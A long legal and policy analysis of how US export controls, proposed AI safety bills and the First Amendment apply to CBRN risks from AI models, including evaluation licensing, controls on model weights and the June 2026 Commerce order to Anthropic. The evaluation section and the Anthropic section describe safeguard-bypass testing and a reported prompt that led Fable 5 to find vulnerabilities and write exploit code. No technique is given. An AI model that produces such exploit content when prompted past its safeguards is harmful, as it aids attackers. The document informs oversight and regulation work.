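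Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models themselves. Two Democrats and a Republican released the text on 2 December, only as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Models would have to meet government safety standards and be tested before a company used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that violations would bring civil penalties. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though this liability might not apply when a user deliberately asks for help with a weapon.

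These bills would greatly change the duties of the firm with ten million anonymous users. Under the export rules, those duties depend mainly on what the firm knows about a particular customer. Under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI draft, the firm would have to satisfy a regulator about the model before any user got access. This requirement would apply whether the one dangerous user lived in Ohio or abroad, and whether or not the firm had any reason to suspect that person.

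Supporters also want duties that companies can't abandon. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation was necessary to put independent monitors in every AI company.

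Some gaps would remain. No US regulator can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also targeted a handful of large companies, so its main duties probably would not have covered a biological design tool that cost $10,000 to train.

### The case for using existing powers now

LawAI itself correctly expected the government to rely on old statutes for some time, because new legislation might be "many months or even years away". Twenty-nine months later, the main proposals are two bills and a discussion draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce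 any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if the next Congress enacted the draft as early as January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028.

BIS can act much faster. On 26 August 2022 it sent the chipmaker Nvidia an is-informed letter that immediately required a licence for exports of certain chips to China and Russia. Closing loopholes took longer. After BIS issued a broader chip rule that October, Nvidia designed new chips that complied with it, and BIS did not restrict those until October 2023.

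A new statute could also leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, saying the bill arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. People who want strong oversight might reasonably prefer existing powers, even if they are awkward to use, to a weak new law.

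The White House is also acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releasing models. But a later president could drop that approach as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rules.

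The delay is a good reason to use existing powers in the meantime, but they aren't sufficient. BIS can stop a company from exporting a dangerous model, but it probably can't stop the same company from offering it to Americans at home. The SAFE AI draft would deal with this case sooner than its 18-month timetable suggests, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress can agree on only one part of the draft soon, that power would probably add the most to what officials can already do about CBRN risks.

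## The view that export controls hinder safety testing

All three proposals in Congress depend on somebody testing models. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in December 2025 that US export controls hinder that testing. Many of the world's best biosecurity experts are not American, and under the deemed-export rule a US company may need a licence before it lets a foreign expert read its model's output. The company can use only US citizens and accept a weaker test, risk breaking the law, or wait for the licence while competitors release their models. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that rules against the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely.

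### What an evaluation produces

Testers try to find out whether a model would help someone at each stage of making a weapon. In the evaluations that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, testers give the model long, multi-step tasks, ask it short conceptual questions and hold extended conversations with it. They may also have it engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a new pathogen, and they record how easily someone could bypass its safeguards.

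Safety testing produces prompts, transcripts, marking guides and a final report, and export law doesn't treat them all alike. A score of 61% on a virology test contains no information about how to produce anything, so it is hard to see how it could be "technology" under the EAR. A transcript probably is "technology" if it contains a correct, unpublished account of how to produce a listed toxin. An expert's marking guide may be too, as may the examples engineers need to build a filter that blocks such answers.

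Developers also share this material outside the company. They have used third-party testers such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and government partners such as the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

### When showing a colleague the results is an export

A company can export controlled technology without handing over a file. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a "release" includes any oral or written exchange of the technology with a foreign person, as well as letting that person see something that reveals it. Letting a foreign expert read a transcript over an American colleague's shoulder can be enough. Emailing the transcript to an expert in another country would be an ordinary export, so moving the expert abroad wouldn't avoid the controls.

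Immigration status matters as well as nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. A company can therefore show a transcript to a French virologist with a green card but might need permission to show it to one on a temporary work visa.

Academic researchers have more freedom. The EAR don't cover technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it, and those researchers can show drafts to foreign co-authors and reviewers. But if a company keeps its results "restricted or proprietary", those results can become subject to the EAR. A careful safety team will usually want to keep its most dangerous transcripts secret, so it loses an exemption it might have had if it had planned to publish them.

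Even a team made up only of Americans may worry that getting a model to describe weapons work violates section 744.6, the rule on services by US persons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith test is lawful. They are probably right, since the test isn't part of any weapons programme, but BIS had issued no guidance confirming this when they wrote.

### Permission under the EAR and the ITAR

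The EAR's licence-free treatment of Australia Group members should mean less delay for many evaluators than the argument first suggests. When Bloomfield and colleagues specify where the foreign experts come from, they name Canada, the UK and EU member states, all of which belong to the group.

License Exception GOV, which covers government work, will help few other evaluators. The eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* allows exports of many items to agencies of cooperating governments for their official use. Singapore and Taiwan are on the list of cooperating governments but not in the Australia Group, so a government tester there might qualify, but a Singaporean at a private laboratory in California would not. The exception also covers some joint programmes between the United States and foreign governments, but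 not for items BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons.

Another paragraph of the exception looks more useful. It has no similar exclusion, and it lets a company transfer technology under a contract with a US agency if the contract provides for the technology. A developer might be able to use it for testing under a contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It would not cover tests the developer arranges on its own.

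The ITAR are much harder to work with. Their exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so sharing it even with these close allies requires State Department authorisation. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, an informal talk with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax could require authorisation.

The two systems also treat past citizenship differently. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The ITAR's definition of an export, *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, treats a release as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

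### One team with three nationalities

For example, an American, a Canadian and a South African might work in the same San Francisco office. The Canadian and the South African are on temporary work visas, and South Africa is not in the Australia Group. Their employer asks them to test a new model's answers about a toxin on the control list and a biological agent modified for military use. If the answers include controlled information about both, the rules would probably apply as follows.

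| Team member | Information about the listed toxin (EAR) | Information about the military agent (ITAR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | No licence | No authorisation |
| Canadian | Often no licence | State Department authorisation |
| South African | BIS licence, unless an exception applies | State Department authorisation |

The employer can't sort the transcripts in advance by who may read them, because nobody knows which ones contain controlled information until someone has read them. If the Canadian or the South African types the question, the answer appears on their screen before anyone has classified it. The American therefore has to run the riskiest tests and read the results first.

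Classifying technical information usually takes an expert hours, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. If 200 transcripts looked worrying and each took two hours, the American expert would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The employer could save time by treating every worrying transcript as ITAR data, but then two of its three experts couldn't help judge the model's most dangerous answers.

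If the South African got a green card, the deemed-export rule would no longer apply to them. If the Canadian had once been an Iranian citizen, a release would still count as an export to Canada under the EAR, but under the ITAR it would count as an export to both Canada and Iran.

The South African might even find it easier to see the toxin results at a British testing firm in London. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a rule, only for employers outside the United States, that lets a firm show technology it can lawfully receive to a permanent employee of another nationality if the firm takes certain precautions. One accepted set includes a non-disclosure agreement, screening for substantive contacts with arms-embargoed countries, and records that the firm keeps for at least five years.

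US companies can reduce the risk of accidental releases with a "Technology Control Plan". Just Security recommends that AI developers log what staff do with internal models, screen and train those staff, and audit compliance regularly. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use such plans. But the South African would still need a licence to read the toxin transcripts.

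### A month or more against a few weeks

Competition pushes AI companies to finish their evaluations in weeks, and a first licence may take longer than that. The San Francisco team could need permission from BIS for one person and from the State Department for two. If the tests showed that the safeguards were too weak, the engineers repairing them might also need permission.

Multiyear licences make the delay much less serious for a company that plans ahead, because it can name its regular foreign testers in one application and then share results with them repeatedly. But State Department authorisations cover specified technical data, and evaluations are meant to discover what the model can do. Results showing an unexpected ability could fall outside the authorisation, and so could a tester who joined late.

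There is little public evidence of how much testing the rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues' article is mainly a legal analysis and gives no example of a test that a company cancelled or narrowed. Outside testing has continued, including SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But a company has no reason to announce that it kept a foreign expert away from some of its transcripts, so the rules could be weakening tests without outsiders noticing.

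The June 2026 order to Anthropic is a public example of export controls applied to a developer's own staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. This covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, including any who worked on safety tests. On 26 June a second letter exempted those employees for Mythos 5, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but did not address exemptions for Fable 5.

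Those letters show that the Commerce Department can make an exception for a particular company in 14 days when it wants to. But they concerned access to the models and arose from cybersecurity worries, so they aren't direct evidence of what would happen with biological test results.

### OpenAI's request and the agencies' response

OpenAI had asked for a more general solution the previous autumn. On 27 October, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI wanted BIS and the State Department to give general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in CBRN safety work, or to confirm that companies didn't need them, so that companies could work with "vetted personnel" without a long licensing process.

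The request did not specify who would do the vetting or which "other sensitive domains" it covered. By contrast, Lehane's request in the same document for legal immunity for child-safety testing required strict containment and protocols cleared by a Justice Department office or a similarly reputable body.

Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor the State Department appears to have publicly granted the request by early December 2026. As of April, BIS's regulations listed activities that do not count as exports, such as launching a spacecraft or storing properly encrypted files, but AI safety testing was not among them. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) dealt with chips and foreign data centres, and its summary mentions no authorisation for safety testers. Individual companies may have received licences, which are usually confidential.

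A company can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular activity needs a licence. This is an easier way to get the confirmation that OpenAI wanted, but the company can't rely on the opinion as a ruling on whether an item is subject to the EAR.

Action by both agencies would still not cover some safety testing for nuclear risks. The Energy Department separately controls technology for producing special nuclear material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb). BIS can't waive those controls, and OpenAI's request did not mention the Energy Department.

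### Liability as a reason to test

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export controls also give companies a reason to test, because a company may be liable for information that foreign users get from its public model. A company that takes this risk seriously will want to know what its model can reveal before releasing it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the agencies to make testing easier while keeping companies concerned about what they release.

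This incentive works best when a company can fix what it finds. If testers discover that a model gives out controlled information, the company can reduce its legal risk by blocking those answers. But if its engineers can't block them reliably, the test results could count against the company, as a published safety finding might. BIS could help by announcing that it will count thorough testing in a company's favour when it sets civil penalties.

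### A safe harbour for evaluators

Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to publish guidance that confirms good-faith evaluations don't violate the US-person rule, explains which licences evaluators should use and sets deadlines for decisions. They also propose a safe harbour, with a new licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then share test material with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time.

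The proposal includes limits to prevent abuse. The safe harbour might cover only people from specified low-risk countries, and organisations might have to screen their staff and follow biosecurity protocols. They would also keep records for government review and undergo periodic audits. These conditions are much tighter than those in OpenAI's request.

A company could still abuse the safe harbour by calling ordinary product development an evaluation. To show its foreign engineers controlled production methods, for example, it might add a few test questions to a project and describe the whole project as safety work. The agencies could make this harder by requiring a written test plan in advance and limiting access to the material to people who need it for the test.

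Espionage would be harder to prevent. A foreign government could recruit someone at an approved testing firm, and an audit six months later wouldn't recover the information. The record-keeping rule would also create collections of the models' most dangerous answers, which the firms would have to protect from theft.

The country limit would make the safe harbour less risky but also less useful. If the low-risk list resembled the Australia Group, the EAR exception would add little, because nationals of those countries already need no licence for much of the material. The South African in San Francisco would still have to wait for a licence. Most of the benefit would come from the ITAR exemption, which would give Canadian and British experts access to information about agents modified for military use. A leak of that information could also do the most harm.

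The guidance on US persons should come first, since it would release no technical information. For testers from countries outside the Australia Group, BIS could let US employers use the precautions it already accepts from employers abroad, at least for the less sensitive material. The ITAR exemption calls for more caution, so the State Department could begin with fast, multiyear authorisations for a few named testing organisations and extend them to others if audits found no leaks.

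## Can model weights be controlled like other exports?

Safety testers have trouble with export law because nobody can classify a model's answer until someone has read it. The law is simpler to apply to weights, which are a file on particular computers. The developer usually knows who has a copy, and sending the file to a customer abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. China has drafted controls on weights too.

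The fullest official argument for controlling model weights is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, but without trained weights the model's output is meaningless. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, so few groups without a copy of the weights could produce their own.

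Model weights are stored in files that are easy to copy. BIS warned that a single leak could give a terrorist organisation permanent access to everything a model can do. Customs officers can't catch an electronic transfer at a port, and SIPRI notes that proving one took place may require a forensic audit of the exporter's computers.

### Software or technology

Model weights might fit either of two export law categories, software or technology. BIS listed them as technology under ECCN 4E091, where the "E" marks the technology group (software entries have a "D"). Software seems the more natural category, and BIS itself described AI models as software programs in the Diffusion Rule.

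Whether weights count as technology or software affects a developer's own staff. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software, which only a machine can readily use. If weights are technology, a company might need a licence before a foreign engineer in its California office can work with them. BIS avoided most of this problem in 2025 by exempting people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured destinations.

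Weights less obviously meet the definition of technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, defines technology much as the EAR do, and its examples include blueprints, formulae, manuals and "models". SIPRI thinks "models" could conceivably include trained AI models. But nobody can read a production method from billions of numbers the way an engineer can from a blueprint. A company could argue that its weights become a source of information only when someone runs them. BIS avoided that argument by giving weights their own entry.

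### The "required" and "specially designed" tests

Without such an entry, BIS can apply the control list to weights only through a close connection with another listed item, such as a toxin. Technology must be "required" for that item, which the EAR define as "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions that the list controls. Software entries often similarly cover only software "specially designed" for a listed item.

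A general-purpose model will usually fail both tests. The same weights that answer a question about a toxin also draft emails and correct code, so it is hard to call them peculiarly responsible for anything on the list. The EAR's definition of "specially designed" also excludes software that its makers developed for general use, without a particular type of item in mind. A model can therefore outscore human virologists and still fail, because the tests depend mainly on how specific the item is and little on how much it helps.

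The weights of a biological model are more likely to count as controlled technology if the model is narrow. Suppose a vaccine company trains a small model only on its unpublished records of producing one listed toxin, so that the model can advise its engineers on the process. The weights' only purpose then concerns a controlled item. If BIS accepts that weights can be information, these probably count as technology for producing the toxin.

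Few biological models are as narrow as that. RoseTTAFold, the protein tool that cost about $10,000 to train, predicts the structures of all kinds of proteins, so it would probably fail for the same reason as a chatbot. The closest entry on the list is ECCN 2D352, which since 2021 has covered software designed for certain DNA synthesisers and assemblers that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. A design tool that isn't made for one of those machines seems to fall outside this entry.

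Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, produces harder cases. If the vaccine company fine-tuned a general model on its toxin records, only the changes to the model would be specific to the toxin. Engineers can store such changes in a small separate file, which BIS could plausibly control without controlling the original model. If the company merged the changes into the model, BIS would have to decide whether a small controlled part makes the whole file controlled.

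SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of purpose at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have too many uses to meet the "required" test, but a data set selected, labelled and structured for a task is better evidence of what the model is for. This approach would work well for the vaccine company but badly for a developer that trained on most of the internet, including dangerous papers, with no particular purpose in mind. National authorities also interpret the tests differently, so two governments could classify the same file in different ways.

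### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS didn't have to apply either test under ECCN 4E091, because the entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the total for training a simple network at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training examples. Each example takes two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. By this formula, a language model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

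BIS also anticipated that a developer might train a small model on the answers of a large one. If a single unpublished model had generated the data for more than a tenth of the small model's training operations, the developer had to add the operations used to train the larger model to the small model's total.

Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. BIS would review applications for most destinations with a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the 18 favoured destinations, which included the UK, Japan and Germany, could receive weights without applying for a licence if they met security conditions. This exception did not cover sites in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. It placed no new restriction on foreign customers who used a model over the internet.

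Two exclusions made the entry much narrower than the threshold alone would have. The entry excluded all open weights. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the entry wouldn't cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one.

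The exclusion made sense for general ability, but it left a gap for weapons. A closed model could trail the best open one on mathematics and coding benchmarks and still be better at virology. The exclusion also didn't depend on where the open model came from, so a foreign developer could have lifted the control on some American models by releasing a stronger open model.

### How the entry ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS announced in May, before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule, although the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* had told clients not to expect BIS to reverse course on AI export controls "anytime soon".

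The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed it with the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, noting that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The licensing system for weights was therefore never tested in practice, and companies had little reason to challenge it in court.

In its November rule, BIS still cites the concern behind the entry, the development of more effective weapons of mass destruction, as a reason to keep computing power from certain foreign companies. But it has no list entry for the weights of a dangerous model that an American company has already trained.

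### Why computing power is a poor measure of weapons risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. Compute is a practical measure because developers plan it before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will apply. They can also measure it without getting the model to demonstrate a dangerous capability.

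But a proxy for general performance does not necessarily measure weapons risk. In the same rule, BIS gave the example of a model that was trained on chemical or biological data and could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model can be much smaller than the one behind a chatbot.

RoseTTAFold was trained for four weeks on eight chips. Even if each chip had performed 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a much later Nvidia chip, the training would have used about 2 × 10^22 operations, or about one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. At that speed, the same eight chips would need almost 400 years to reach the threshold.

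Lowering the threshold for biology is of limited help. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. RoseTTAFold, trained with about a fifth as many operations, would still have fallen below it. A threshold low enough to cover such a tool would also cover much ordinary academic work.

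The fine-tuning provision left another gap. A company could have added up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of further training to an open model and kept the result private, without ECCN 4E091 covering it. That allowance is more than 1,000 times the generous estimate of RoseTTAFold's training compute. BIS wanted to protect people who adapt open models for harmless uses, but the allowance would also have exempted a private model trained intensively on pathogens.

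| Weights | Under ECCN 4E091 as written | Since its removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed general model above the threshold and ahead of every open model | Licence or licence exception needed | Catch-all controls or a letter from BIS |
| Closed general model behind the best open model | Not covered | Catch-all controls or a letter from BIS |
| Open-weight model | Not covered | Outside the EAR if "published" |
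| Small closed model trained on secret data about a listed toxin | Not covered | Possibly controlled as technology for the toxin |

A rule aimed at weapons would work better if it were based on what models can do. Regulators could test this with SecureBio's virology questions, for example, but they would have to decide what score indicates that a model is dangerous and whether to test it with its safeguards on. Open-weight models should be tested with their safeguards off, since users can remove them.

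### The published exclusion

Open weights are not covered by ECCN 4E091, and the exclusion for published material can take them outside the EAR altogether, though the rule on US persons' services can still apply. Under section 734.7, the exclusion covers unclassified technology or software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, including files posted on a website open to everyone.

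The wording probably excludes some models that people loosely call open. If a developer approves each download individually, or forbids users to pass the file on, it hasn't clearly published the weights. Sharing them with 50 selected laboratories would not be publication. It is also uncertain whether a thief who posts stolen weights removes them from the scope of the EAR.

A developer generally doesn't need permission under the EAR to publish model weights. Under ECCN 4E091, a company that wanted to send its best weights to one hospital in Brazil would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused, but it could have posted the same file publicly online without one. The rule's security guidelines for foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also stated that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication of model weights".

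BIS defended this result on the grounds that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now", and it promised to keep watching. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Publishing weights also let small firms build products and independent researchers study safety.

BIS could narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has for other kinds of file. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. BIS could add the weights of certain models to these exceptions, but it would also need a new list entry or some other licence requirement for them. The exception would have to apply before release, although Khawam (2026) argues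 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints afterwards.

### The encryption cases

A rule against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

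Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to effective court review.

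*Bernstein* is less useful to AI developers than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the encryption rules, so the court never issued a final ruling. The panel's reasoning also depended on programmers using source code to explain ideas to one another, and the panel stressed that it wasn't treating all software as expressive.

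The Sixth Circuit's 2000 decision in *Junger v. Daley* is firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials had told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence for an electronic copy. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code does. It pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way".

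### Printed guns

In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. People had reportedly downloaded them more than 100,000 times by the time the State Department ordered the group to take them down as unlicensed exports of technical data. The group sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the order while the case continued. The majority thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the group's speech. It didn't decide whether the files were protected speech.

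The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. BIS then created its exception for printable gun files in a 2020 rule that moved most of these items to its own list. After seven years, the litigation had led to a workable regulation but had not clearly resolved the constitutional question.

Weights resemble a printable gun file more than they resemble Bernstein's source code, because people mostly obtain weights and gun files to run them. But a gun file is for making a gun, while nearly everyone who downloads a language model wants it for something harmless. A ban on publishing the model would therefore burden far more lawful activity than a ban on publishing the gun file.

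### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a limit on transmitting weights targets the dangerous things they enable rather than any message. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

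The case for treating a model's output as speech is stronger. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. This argument doesn't directly show that weights are speech. But weights result from those choices, and a person who can't obtain an open model can't receive its answers, so a court that accepted Bartholdi's reasoning might well extend it to weights. Researchers also publish weights so others can check and build on their work, which looks more like scientific communication than Rozenshtein's description implies.

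Another article in Lawfare warns that lawmakers risk losing in court if they are vague about which part of an AI system they are regulating. Whether the weights are sold or published probably matters just as much. A company that sends a secret file to one foreign customer isn't addressing the public, so its free-speech claim looks weak, while a university that posts its model for everyone has a much better one.

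If courts apply the standard from *Junger*, a rule like ECCN 4E091 would be vulnerable because the government would have to explain how a threshold of 10^26 operations directly reduces the risk of biological weapons when it misses the specialised models. That gap also made the rule poor policy. A rule based on tests of weapons-related ability would be easier to defend.

### Licensing with safeguards

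In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway.

The standard model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The ruling required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to block a film, to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected rather than leave the exhibitor to sue. The court then had to rule promptly. Under similar rules for weights, BIS might have a fixed number of days to test a model before it had to either allow publication or ask a judge to stop it.

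Under current export law, by contrast, BIS can refuse a licence, the applicant appeals within the Commerce Department, and the courts have only a limited role. Much the same features troubled the *Bernstein* panel. BIS might not need every *Freedman* safeguard, since the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that content-neutral permit systems can do without some of them. But a system designed to satisfy *Freedman* would have a good chance of being upheld however the courts classify weights.

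Vagle's approach has drawbacks for the government. Officials would have to show a judge, probably in closed session, how a model can help someone make a weapon. A short deadline might also pass before testing is finished. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the weights to stay private until the judge rules, provided that the judge also has a deadline.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. The most defensible rule would probably cover only models that testing had shown to give substantial help with listed weapons agents, and would treat their weights much as BIS treats printable gun files. Such a rule could cover a small biological model as easily as a large chatbot, if someone tested the model before release. It would do nothing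 about weights that are already public or that foreign developers publish outside US jurisdiction.

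## Is using a hosted model an export? The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Controls on weights don't affect most users of the leading US models, because those users never receive the weights. BIS had told companies for years that remote use of software wasn't an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different position in an order to Anthropic, and withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

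The reported concern was hacking, not CBRN weapons, but the legal theory behind the order doesn't depend on what makes a model dangerous. If giving a foreigner a login counts as an export, BIS can apply its licensing system to hosted models, including the catch-all for chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise, BIS has to rely on its separate power to regulate services by US persons.

### From launch to withdrawal

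Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5's safeguards covered hacking and also some biology and chemistry requests, which it passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*.

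Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and accounts of what happened next conflict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to former White House AI czar David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

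At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The order also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

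Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

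More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

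On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, after his department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also flagged more harmless coding requests.

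Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. The law firm is not neutral, since it represented a customer that sued over the order, but its description of the letter matches Sobhan's.

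The episode seems to have affected later releases. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, apparently without an export order. In September, Anthropic kept its own split between public and restricted models, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

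*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and recommends open-weight models as one safeguard. Wider use of these models could make weapons risks harder to control, because no provider monitors how people use them.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a statute and a regulation. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technology essential to national security. In the text reproduced by LegalFix, the secretary may do so temporarily by notifying a particular person that an export needs a licence, which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

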